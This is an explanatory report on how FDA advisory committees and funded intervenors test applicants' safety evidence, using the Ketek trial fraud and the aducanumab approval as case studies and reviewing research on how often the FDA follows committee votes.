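# Advisory committees and funded intervenors as challengers of applicants' safety evidence

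## Why do safety regulators need outsiders to test an applicant's evidence?

A company that wants to sell a new drug or run a nuclear reactor in the United States must first persuade a federal agency that the drug or reactor is safe enough. The company, called the applicant, supplies most of the evidence. It designs the tests, runs them or pays others to run them, and writes up the results. By the time it applies, it usually knows far more about the drug or reactor than the agency does. The agency's employees then examine the application, a step called the staff review.

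Contested review is any procedure in which someone other than the applicant and the regulator's staff tests the applicant's safety evidence, and the regulator must hear them before it decides. Advisory committees and intervenors do most of this testing. An advisory committee is a panel of outside experts. An intervenor is a person or group that joins the proceeding as a party, often to oppose the applicant. Both take time and money, so the case for using them depends on what the applicant and a competent staff can both miss.

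### One application, from submission to decision

To get a drug approved, a firm that has finished its animal studies and human trials files a new drug application with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which calls the applicant the sponsor. According to FDA's *Step 4*, a guide to drug review, the application is meant to demonstrate that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use, and it must include reports on all studies, data and analyses. It closely resembles what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

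The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the file is fit for review, and the review team then has six to ten months to review it. Physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each examine their own part, inspectors visit some of the trial sites, and a senior official makes the decision. The FDA states in its consumer guide that it "relies on data that sponsors submit" for all of this.

Problems with the evidence can arise before it reaches the agency, because the applicant chooses the patients, the dose, the comparison drug and the length of follow-up, and sees the results first. *Our Censored Journals*, an essay by a critic of the industry, recounts Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in depressed children. Company documents from 1998 show that GlaxoSmithKline had concluded that the drug did not work and that it could not show the data even to the regulator. It planned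 to publish the "positive" parts, and a 2001 journal article called the drug safe and effective for children. Applicants are legally required to submit complete and accurate data, but an agency can act only on the omissions it discovers.

In the case of the antibiotic Ketek, the weak evidence did reach the FDA, and the later stages are unusually well documented. Andrew von Eschenbach, then the FDA's commissioner, gave Congress the agency's chronology (von Eschenbach (2007)). The manufacturer, Aventis, applied in February 2000. In April 2001 an FDA advisory committee supported approval for pneumonia, but its members worried about harm to the liver, heart and eyes and wanted more data, above all for sinusitis and bronchitis. The FDA held off on approval and asked for more evidence. In July 2002 Aventis submitted Study 3014, a trial of about 24,000 patients at some 1,800 sites that compared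 Ketek with an established antibiotic.

An FDA medical reviewer noted that the trial was large enough to detect, with 95 percent confidence, a harm that strikes at least one patient in 4,000. If half the patients, or 12,000 people, took Ketek and the harm were that common, each of them would have a 0.99975 chance of escaping it. The chance that all of them would escape it is 0.99975 multiplied by itself 12,000 times, or about 5 percent. But this reasoning holds only if the doctors at the trial sites looked for cases and recorded them.

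The records from the busiest site were worthless. The Senate Finance Committee (2006) reported after its own investigation that the physician there enrolled 407 patients, though the protocol recommended between 4 and 50 per site. In all, 72 sites enrolled more than 50. Representative Bart Stupak also pointed to forged signatures on consent forms and the absence of any side effects among the first 300 patients, at the hearing published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008).

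Two private firms were in a position to stop this, and both were working for Aventis. PPD monitored the trial. Copernicus was its institutional review board, the body that reviews a study's ethics and protects its patients. A PPD employee visited the site in February 2002, feared for the patients and telephoned Copernicus, which did nothing. The founder of Copernicus later put that down to human error. She also testified that her firm had earned $375,000 from the study and that checking whether data were true was not its role. None of the companies alerted the FDA. A routine FDA audit uncovered the fraud, and the physician went to prison. (A federal prosecutor declined to charge Aventis, reasoning that a conviction was unlikely when the FDA had approved the drug without relying on the study.)

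By mid-November 2002 the FDA's reviewers knew that the site was under criminal investigation. On January 2, 2003, a team leader asked how much to tell the advisory committee, and the office director replied that time spent on the subject would not be "productive". On January 8 the agency presented Study 3014 to the committee with that site's data included and did not mention the problem. The committee voted 11 to 1 in favor of Ketek for pneumonia and sinusitis, and 8 to 4 for bronchitis.

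Von Eschenbach said in defence that agency policy forbids disclosing a pending investigation, that inspectors had so far visited only three of the roughly 1,800 sites, and that their findings were preliminary. These reasons explain the silence, but the committee members still voted on a study that the agency already had reason to doubt. Some of them told the Senate investigators that the FDA should have informed them, in confidence if necessary, and that knowing might have changed what they did.

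Despite the vote, the FDA withheld approval again two weeks later, partly because of the doubts about Study 3014. In March 2004 its inspectors recorded "multiple instances of fraud" and could not vouch for the data from any site, according to a release from Senator Grassley's office, *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*. The agency then set the study aside and approved Ketek for three uses, based on other trials and on side-effect reports from an estimated 3.7 million uses abroad. As the FDA acknowledged, doctors under-report side effects, which is one reason to want a large controlled trial.

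The drug's label in April 2004 did not list severe liver injury. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* ran statistical screens on side-effect reports, and the earliest screens to detect the problem did so 18 to 20 months after launch. The FDA added a warning in June 2006. In February 2007, after two advisory committees jointly reviewed newer data, the agency removed two of the drug's three approved uses.

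Ketek complicates the case for outsiders. The agency's own inspectors caught the fraud, while the outside experts endorsed the drug based on partly fraudulent data. But those experts saw only what the company and the agency chose to show them, and nobody at the meeting both knew about the problem and had a reason to raise it.

### The limits of staff review

Staff reviewers mostly work on the applicant's data. An FDA handbook page, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, describes much of the primary review as an attempt to "confirm and validate the sponsor's conclusion". Reviewers may rerun the statistics, look at a subgroup the company passed over, or dispute which patients should count. These checks are good at finding errors of analysis but much less good at finding a trial the company never ran or a patient who was never ill. Inspections can catch some of these problems, but they are limited.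 By the FDA's now dated figures, its drug center inspected 300 to 400 clinical investigators a year, while Study 3014 alone had more than 1,800 sites.

Regulators are also short of time and expertise. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has accepted time goals for its reviews. The fees also pay for more reviewers, so their net effect on review quality is unclear. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements in 2025. Expertise is even scarcer when a product is novel, because most of the people who understand it may work for the applicant.

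Regulators also face political pressure. An executive order has directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, has argued that rising demand for electricity requires faster licensing, while insisting that the agency remains independent (Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). A Newsday commentary, *FDA turmoil* (2026), accused the administration of tying certain drug approvals to political considerations, though an opinion piece proves little about any one decision. Staff who report to political appointees are badly placed to resist such pressure or to tell the public about it.

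The last weakness is that officials deal with the same firms for years and become invested in their own past decisions. Senator Charles Grassley told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in February 2007 that drug companies seemed to feel they had "a seat at the table" at the FDA. He also objected that the officials who approved a drug had more power than those who monitored its safety afterwards, and so had to judge whether their own approval had been a mistake. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) fits that description. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*, an article by another critic, reports that a week before the drug's maker, Merck, withdrew it, senior FDA officials were asking why one of the agency's safety scientists was studying its harms, since the agency had no regulatory problem with it. In the Ketek case, a former reviewer alleged "overt internal pressure"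 to alter conclusions, and Pink Sheet's *Contentious Ketek correspondence* noted that FDA officials did not address the charge in their published reply.

None of this shows that staff reviews usually go wrong, and there is a respectable case against adding outsiders. *Agency Funding of Indigent Public Interest Intervenors in Administrative Proceedings* (1976), an article that favours paying intervenors, sets out the opponents' view: Congress had made the NRC itself responsible for protecting the public, its procedures had worked, and intervenors had contributed little except delay. An appeal panel inside the NRC disagreed. It wrote that many of the substantial safety and environmental issues before the licensing boards "were raised in the first instance by an intervenor", and that this was no criticism of the staff's diligence. The panel's members had heard these cases but did not count them.

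### Two kinds of outside challenger

An advisory committee judges an applicant's evidence and advises the regulator. The FDA has about 30 of them, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The agency appoints the members, checks them for financial conflicts and convenes them in public meetings where the company and members of the public may speak. The committee often votes on questions such as whether to approve the drug, and the FDA then makes the final decision. The counterpart in nuclear power is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which the Atomic Energy Act established to advise the NRC on reactor hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

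An intervenor takes a side. It might be a residents' group near a planned reactor, a county, or a consumer organisation in a dispute over electricity rates. Once the regulator admits it, the intervenor has a party's rights, such as filing evidence and questioning witnesses. A committee member who finds the applicant's evidence sound ought to say so, but an intervenor's job is to look for flaws and argue them. In reactor licensing, the intervenor must first win admission for a specific, supported objection, known as a contention. An admitted contention leads to a hearing (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)).

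That right is expensive to use. According to the 1976 article on agency funding, lawyers' fees in a complicated proceeding came to over $100,000 at the time, and expert witnesses cost another $40,000 to $50,000. The applicant has a product to sell afterwards, but its opponents usually don't. If the opponents make a reactor safer, everyone nearby benefits, whether or not they helped to pay.

The usual remedy is intervenor funding, which pays for an intervenor's lawyers, experts and time, either in advance or after the decision. State utility regulators call it intervenor compensation, which Daily Energy Insider describes as reimbursing people or groups for the cost of taking part. Some programmes pay only those in need. Under Minnesota's rules, published by the state's Revisor of Statutes, an intervenor has insufficient resources if it could not afford to participate effectively without reimbursement.

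A challenger can be well chosen, well paid and right, and still have no effect if the people in charge are free to ignore it. Some systems therefore impose a duty to respond, which requires the regulator or the applicant to answer a challenger's findings in writing. They can still disagree, but their reasons go on the record, where a court, a legislature or a later reviewer can examine them.

| | Advisory committee | Intervenor |
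|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them? | The regulator appoints the members | They put themselves forward; the regulator decides whether to admit them |
| Who pays them? | The regulator | Themselves and their donors, unless intervenor funding is available |
| What may they see? | Mainly what the applicant and the staff present | The public record, plus whatever the rules oblige the other parties to disclose |
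| What may they do? | Ask questions, discuss the evidence in public, vote, advise | File evidence, question witnesses, argue a case, appeal |
| Must anyone answer them? | It varies; the FDA considers the advice and may decide otherwise | Yes, on admitted issues: someone must rule on the objection |

This report uses these five points throughout to compare challengers and to identify where a challenge failed. The Ketek committee of 2003, for example, had qualified members and a clear question to vote on, but it went wrong on the third point, what its members could see.

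The same question now arises for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their developers design and run most of the safety tests and know more about the models than any government does. Lawmakers are weighing whether a regulator should be able to hold such a model back, but outsiders do not yet have a settled right to test the developer's evidence before the regulator decides.

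## How does an FDA advisory committee examine a company's evidence?

An FDA advisory committee meets only when the agency wants its advice. The FDA said in a statement printed in Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees* that the decision to convene one is discretionary and usually rests with the division reviewing the product. The reviewers whose work a committee would test therefore usually decide whether it meets. Peter Lurie, head of the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, told the same outlet that drugs with clear evidence either way seldom go to a committee, while hard cases and the first drugs of a new class often do. The agency now holds far fewer of these meetings than in 2010.

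The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires agencies across the US government to keep their advisory committees' advice independent and open to the public. The FDA's own regulations cover committee members' appointment, pay and removal. The agency can also get outside advice without following the 1972 act, by holding what it calls expert panels. It held five in 2025, according to GAO.

### Who sits on a committee

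Standing members serve for up to four years. The FDA normally invites nominations in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but the health secretary or the FDA commissioner may also appoint people directly. The agency can add temporary members, such as specialists in the disease at issue, for a single meeting. Most members become part-time government employees, and the FDA pays them for their time and travel. The secretary or the commissioner may remove a member for good cause, which includes a bias that prevents objective advice.

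The two committees that review opioid painkillers have a typical make-up. Each has 11 core voting members under its charter, including one who represents consumers, and may also have a non-voting member who represents industry. The FDA invited about 29 people to each meeting, because it held joint sessions and added temporary members.

Appointments can matter a great deal when a vote is close. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that an FDA panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides in July 2026, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective. These unapproved drugs are popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, had reported before the vote that some of the panel's experts promoted such products. FDA staff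 had also raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Two months after the vote, FDA (2026) announced a nationwide drive to recruit scientists and consumer representatives for its committees.

### Conflicts of interest

Federal law generally bars members from meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. Before each meeting they fill in a confidential form about their investments, consulting work, grants and other ties to the topic. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on these disclosures and do not check them against other sources.

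FDA staff check members for financial conflicts, such as shares in the company, and for "appearance issues", meaning relationships that would lead a reasonable person to doubt the member's impartiality. A member with either problem normally sits out the meeting (recusal). If the agency decides it needs the member's expertise, it can waive a financial conflict, but it must publish the size and nature of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. It can also authorize a member with an appearance issue to take part, and it keeps those authorizations confidential.

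GAO counted recusals and waivers for conflicts of interest at 17 advisory committee meetings on opioids between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent 496 invitations. Members were absent because of a conflict 15 times (3 percent), and the agency granted seven appearance authorizations and one waiver. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. Over roughly the same period, the committee on cancer drugs had 57 recusals and 24 waivers among 673 invitations. Low counts may mean that a committee's members have few conflicts or that they disclose few of them, and GAO's figures don't show which.

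Outsiders also cannot easily tell which financial interests the FDA will accept in a committee member. A 2012 law required the agency to publish guidance on how it reviews these interests. The FDA's older guidance set out a ten-step procedure for deciding who could take part, but the agency withdrew it in 2019 to update it. In March 2026, the replacement was still an unpublished draft. GAO asked the agency to set a timetable for publishing it and to post its current method in the meantime, and the health department generally agreed.

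The FDA's leaders have concentrated on industry representatives, a more visible group. In April 2025 the commissioner announced that the agency would remove them from its committees wherever the law allowed. The legal exception is large, because Congress requires the committees that advise on new drugs to include a representative of drug manufacturers. Industry representatives have no vote, and everyone in the room knows whose interests they represent.

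Patient and consumer representatives' ties to industry are harder to see. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman, 2026) summarises a study of nearly 240 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At nearly 40 percent of them, at least one such representative had active ties to an advocacy group that took money from drugmakers. At 11 percent, the group's funders included the company whose product was under review. A consumer representative with ties to a drugmaker-funded group attended 89 percent of the meetings on nervous system drugs. The study's lead author, Genevieve Kanter, considers it reasonable to ask whether such ties affect votes.

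### From the notice to the vote

The FDA announces each advisory committee meeting in the Federal Register. For the November 2020 meeting on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, it also opened a public file for written comments (FDA, 2020). According to Alzforum (2020), a news site on Alzheimer's research, comments that arrived at least two weeks before the meeting went to the committee members, and later ones went only to the agency.

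The members then receive briefing documents, normally one from the company making its case and one from the FDA's staff with their own analysis of the data. Because of a lawsuit by the consumer group Public Citizen, the agency publishes these documents 48 hours before the meeting. Drug applications are otherwise confidential until approval unless the company discloses them, so the documents are often the public's first view of the agency's thinking.

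At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their analyses, and committee members question both. During the open public hearing, anyone with relevant information or views may speak. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose their financial ties but does not require it. At the 17 opioid meetings, 109 of 137 public presentations included a disclosure. Most of those speakers reported no ties, though a few had come at the drug company's request or expense.

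The committee then turns to questions that the FDA has written in advance. Some are only for discussion, and others end in a vote, after which members explain their choices. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 current and former members for *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, and 87 percent gave voting the highest score for importance. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, had suggested that votes could be useful but were not necessary at every meeting. The agency makes the final decision, whatever the result of a vote.

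### Two trials of aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, the protein deposits that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two trials of identical design, Study 301 and Study 302. Together they enrolled 3,285 patients with early disease at 348 sites in 20 countries, according to *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space through understanding the aducanumab data and FDA review*. Patients received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo, and doctors scored their decline on an 18-point scale.

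Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019, after an interim analysis of about half the patients suggested that neither would succeed. But the trials had kept collecting data after the cut-off for that analysis, and with those data included, their results diverged. In Study 302, patients on the high dose worsened by 0.39 points less than those on placebo. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer's Disease* reports this as a 22 percent reduction, which implies that the placebo group worsened by about 1.8 points. In Study 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo. The p-value was 0.83, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a gap at least that large 83 percent of the time.

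The FDA's reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. Two House committees later published the minutes of the reviewers' debate, along with other internal papers, in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022).

The clinical reviewers thought that Study 301 had failed because its patients received too little of the drug. Carriers of the APOE ε4 gene variant were more prone to the drug's main side effect, abnormalities on brain scans, so they started on a lower dose. Partway through, Biogen raised their target to the full dose. By then Study 301 had enrolled more of its patients than Study 302 had, so fewer of its carriers received the full course. The reviewers matched patients in Study 301 who had taken more than eight full doses without a break with similar patients on placebo, and found a benefit like the one in Study 302. They also pointed to a few patients in the high-dose group whose disease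 had advanced unusually fast.

The statistical reviewers tested this explanation against the rest of the data. If more of the drug meant more benefit, the high dose should have done better than the low dose. But among patients under the new dosing rules, the low dose did better than the high dose in Study 302 and about as well in Study 301. Patients without the gene variant could take the full dose from the start, yet they generally benefited less than the carriers. Removing three of the four fastest-declining patients did not change the result of Study 301. The statisticians also distrusted comparisons that did not keep the original random assignment, because people who can tolerate many doses may differ from others in ways that matching does not capture.

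In Study 302, the successful trial, the placebo group seemed to decline faster after the dosing change, which may have made the drug look better. The statisticians also found little or no link between how much plaque a patient lost and how that patient fared. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists, who sided with the clinical reviewers, replied that such a link can be strong across groups even when it doesn't show up in individual patients. The clinical reviewers called the trial's results "exceptionally persuasive" on several measures, but the statistical reviewer wanted another trial.

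### The briefing document and the questions

By the time the committee met, the FDA's neuroscience office had been working with Biogen for more than a year. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020. In September 2019 the statistical reviewer told colleagues in the biostatistics office that the drug fell short of the legal standard. The next month the FDA told Biogen that the evidence pointed towards full approval.

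The FDA's neuroscience office and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the committee instead of separate ones. The FDA had done this nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen saw drafts of the agency's responses, and in October 2020 FDA staff asked the company to move an agency-written paragraph into Biogen's section. The FDA's statisticians learned of the joint document when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due. The final version included their separate review, but an internal FDA inquiry later concluded that it did not appear to give the two sides equal weight. Biogen's shares rose 44 percent when the briefing papers came out, according to Citeline's *Outlook For Biogen's Aducanumab Brightens Based On FDA Clues*.

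The committee met online on November 6, 2020. FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) called for four votes, each with "uncertain" as a third option. *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reported the counts. The second vote was about Study 103, a small early trial with favorable results.

| What the FDA asked | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken alone and "without regard for Study 301", is Study 302 strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
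| Does Study 103 provide supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented "strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect" on the disease process, such as the removal of plaque? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given the exploratory analyses, Study 103 and the effect on the disease process, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as "primary evidence of effectiveness"? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The order and wording of the questions favored the drug. Members had to judge the successful trial before they could weigh the failed one against it. The question about the failed trial then referred to the "understanding provided by the exploratory analyses", although the FDA's reviewers disputed whether those analyses explained anything.

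The members objected to the problem in public. Michael Gold, who worked for the drug company AbbVie and held the non-voting industry seat, asked how anyone could "divorce the two studies from each other" when their designs were identical. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician, called the material "terrifically one-sided" and complained that the FDA's statistician had not given a presentation of his own. That statistician, Tristan Massie, did say at the meeting that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing". In its *Testimony Before the FDA's Peripheral and Central Nervous System Drugs Advisory Committee*, the outside group Public Citizen urged members to recommend against approval.

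The Ketek committee of 2003 voted without knowing that some of its data were suspect. This committee had the conflicting results and the statistician's dissent, and its members used both. Gold's role also complicates the case for the 2025 policy, which targets seats like his.

### Approval on other grounds

Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* describes an extensive effort by FDA reviewers after the meeting to counter or discount the committee's criticisms, including by citing data from two other experimental antibodies. In the spring of 2021, the neuroscience office took the case to a council of senior FDA officials. Most of them agreed with the committee that the evidence fell short, and most recommended a third trial. One council member warned that approving an ineffective drug could expose millions of patients to side effects without any benefit.

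At the same meetings, one senior official suggested accelerated approval. This route lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Here the surrogate would be the loss of plaque. According to the minutes, the council did not pursue the idea because nobody had presented it as an option. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen it would consider accelerated approval, which it granted on June 7, 2021.

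The committee had never discussed accelerated approval. The closest it came was its third vote, on whether the drug affected the disease process, but a drug can clear plaque without helping the patient. On the day of the approval, the head of the FDA's neuroscience office explained the decision in a letter to the committee's chair (Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*). Dunn acknowledged that accelerated approval was "not directly discussed" at the meeting, which had focused on evidence of clinical benefit. The FDA had listed accelerated approval as one of five possible outcomes in June 2019, so it could have asked the committee about it in November 2020 or called the members back the following spring.

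Three committee members resigned within weeks of aducanumab's approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that some of those who left felt the process had "made a mockery" of the committee's role.

The FDA began an inquiry into its dealings with Biogen after complaints from Public Citizen, and finished it a week before the approval. The inquiry found the dealings unusually extensive but appropriate. It faulted the joint briefing document, and recommended using such documents only when the FDA's reviewers agree about the data. In December 2022, after 18 months of work, the House committees' staff were harsher, describing the whole review as atypical. The health department's inspector general opened a wider examination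 of accelerated approval.

Meanwhile the drug failed commercially. Biogen had projected sales of up to $18 billion a year and priced the drug at $56,000 per patient per year. Several large hospitals and insurers declined to offer or cover it, and it earned $3 million in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation the next month. In 2024 it gave up the drug and ended the confirmatory trial.

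Later trials left the value of plaque removal less settled than the critics of 2021 might have expected. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that a related antibody, lecanemab, had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 patients. Two months later another plaque-targeting antibody, Roche's gantenerumab, failed in two trials. Experts could reasonably have disagreed about plaque in November 2020, so the FDA had good reason to ask the committee about it. The committee did affect the outcome. Dunn wrote that its doubts about the conflicting trials led the agency to reconsider accelerated approval, which required Biogen to run another trial. But the members could vote only on the questions the FDA gave them, and once they had publicly rejected the case for ordinary approval, the agency was free to approve the drug on a theory it had never asked them to judge.

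## Do FDA advisory committees change what the agency decides?

The FDA approved aducanumab although no committee member would accept its one successful trial as primary evidence that it worked. Researchers use the term discordance when a regulator decides against its committee's vote. Discordance is fairly uncommon, occurring after 12 to 28 percent of votes in the main studies, depending on the years, the products and how long the researchers waited for a decision. This doesn't show that committees carry great weight with the agency, because the FDA might have made most of the same decisions without them.

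### How often the FDA follows the vote

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which a committee voted on a drug or medical device. They reduced each meeting to one recommendation and compared it with what the FDA did within a year. The two matched in 78 percent of cases. When they differed, the FDA was usually stricter. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports 62 stricter decisions and 21 more lenient ones. Forty-eight of the stricter decisions concerned new products, and the FDA later approved 29 of those products.

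The FDA was slower than its advisers both to let products onto the market and to restrict those already on sale. At 27 of the meetings, the committee considered a safety measure such as a new warning or a withdrawal. In 12 of those cases, the FDA had not taken the recommended measure a year later.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked only at prescription drugs. They read the minutes of 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and matched 298 votes with a clear FDA decision. By November 2022, the agency had acted in line with 262 of those votes (88 percent). It had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that won a favorable vote (97 percent), but had withheld approval from only 40 of the 60 that got an unfavorable one (67 percent). Aaron Kesselheim, one of the team, was among the members who resigned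 over aducanumab.

These figures make the FDA appear more lenient than its advisers, the opposite of what Zhang's team found. Most of the difference comes from how long after the vote the researchers counted approvals. One year after the vote, the agency had not approved 22 of the new drugs that committees supported and had approved eight that they opposed, close to the three-to-one ratio in the earlier study. By November 2022, five supported drugs remained unapproved, and the agency had approved 20 that committees opposed. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favorable vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one. During the longer wait, a company may have run another trial.

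*FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023) reports a commentary by Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California. She suggested, based on the 97 and 67 percent figures, that the FDA was really asking its committees, "What is preventing this drug from being approved right now?" The one-year figures count against this, since the agency had by then followed 88 percent of unfavorable votes and 85 percent of favorable ones. But it approved 20 drugs that committees had opposed without asking a committee to review them again, so no committee judged whatever new evidence had persuaded the agency. The FDA sent six other drugs back to committees, which reversed their earlier votes against them, and it then approved all six.

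Lists of overruled committees can also mislead if they leave out later votes. In *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*, Daval and Kesselheim (2023) include flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, among notable disagreements because a committee opposed it 11 to 0. But their study of the 409 meetings records a later vote in its favor.

A smaller study, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found a level of agreement between the committees and the FDA close to the Daval figure.

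| Study | What it counts | When it checks the FDA's decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 376 meetings on drugs and devices, 2008–2015 | Within one year | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues, all drug votes | 298 votes on approvals, new uses, safety measures and withdrawals, 2010–2021 | November 2022 | 88% |
| Daval and colleagues, new drugs only | 215 votes, 2010–2021 | After one year | 86% |
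| Chaudhry and colleagues | 88 meetings on drug approvals and safety measures, 2017–2021 | Within one year | 85% |

### Why agreement is not influence

Committees favored 147 of the 207 new drugs that Daval's team followed to 2022, and the FDA eventually approved 162. Because the committees and the agency both usually favor approval, they would have agreed on about 62 percent of the drugs even if the agency had picked its 162 at random. They actually agreed on 88 percent, so votes and decisions are clearly linked.

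Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the link. The committee may persuade the FDA, it may anticipate a decision the FDA was going to make anyway, or the FDA may arrange the meeting to get the vote it wants. Members can anticipate the FDA's decision without trying to. If they and the staff draw the same obvious conclusion from the same trial results, they will agree with the FDA almost every time without influencing its decisions.

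The choice of cases makes the rate even harder to interpret. The FDA mostly convenes committees for difficult applications, often to settle disagreements among its own officials, Reshma Ramachandran, a health services researcher at Yale, told KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. A vote could well change the decision in such cases, so committees may matter more there than they would for a typical drug. But *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that some FDA staff thought the agency also held meetings for political cover. If the agency has already made its decision and wants a vote only as cover, the vote has no influence. Both kinds of meeting would produce high agreement between votes and decisions.

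The FDA's questions and briefing documents can also shape the vote. If members defer to the staff's view of the data, their vote partly reflects the agency's own opinion. The agency can further influence the vote by choosing temporary members, who Chaudhry and colleagues found made up half of all voters. If the FDA were picking them for their likely votes, their majority should match its decisions more often than that of the permanent members. It did, 87.5 percent of the time compared with 81 percent, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

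A yes-or-no tally also leaves out much of what members tell the agency. In *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, a critic of the FDA recalls a member who listed serious doubts about a product, added that "I certainly would not want my mother to take it", and voted for it. Researchers would count that vote as support. They would also count aducanumab as a case in which the FDA ignored its committee, although the committee's doubts helped push the agency towards a form of approval that required another trial.

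To measure a committee's influence, researchers need to know what the FDA would have done without the meeting. The simplest way to find out would be for the official in charge to write down a provisional decision, with reasons, before each meeting, and for the agency to release it with the final one. Researchers could then see what changed, including the reasons or the label when the decision stayed the same. Congressional investigators partly reconstructed such a record for aducanumab from internal minutes, but it took them 18 months for that one drug.

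A lottery would give stronger evidence of the committees' effect. The FDA could list the applications that were borderline candidates for a meeting, convene committees for a random half, and compare the two halves on the agency's decisions and the drugs' later safety records. Collecting enough cases would take many years, and companies might object to chance deciding whether a committee reviews their drug.

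Researchers could run a rougher test on past votes. A drug that wins 7 to 6 probably has much the same evidence behind it as one that loses 6 to 7, so if the FDA approved the narrow winners far more often, the vote itself would seem to matter. Zhang and colleagues found that the agency disagreed more often with divided committees. That could mean it gives less weight to a narrow majority, or only that the committee and the agency both found the evidence hard to interpret.

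Daval and Kesselheim describe a study by the political scientist Susan Moffitt of drugs approved between 1986 and 2009. Drugs that had gone to a committee with few or no conflicts of interest later had fewer safety problems on the market. The FDA tends to send committees the harder cases, so one would expect those drugs to have had more problems. This is the most encouraging evidence for the committees, but the FDA did not refer drugs to them at random, and may also have examined the referred drugs more carefully itself.

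### Fewer drugs reach a committee

Committees can influence the FDA's decisions only on the drugs they review. Daval and two colleagues found that 114 of the 482 new drugs the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021, or 24 percent, had gone to a committee first (Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased over the last*, summarizes the paper). The share was 55 percent in 2010 and 59 percent in 2011, but 8 percent in 2020 and 6 percent in 2021, according to Carome (2022), in *Outrage of the Month*. The number of drugs fell from 17 in 2011 to three in 2021.

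These figures leave out drugs that the FDA rejected, some of which also went to committees. The total number of drug meetings, including those on rejected drugs, fell less steeply, from 50 in 2012 to 18 in both 2020 and 2021. The pandemic can explain little of the decline, because the share of new drugs sent to a committee had already fallen by 2017. Daval and Kesselheim count six of 22 in 2016 and only four of 46 in 2017.

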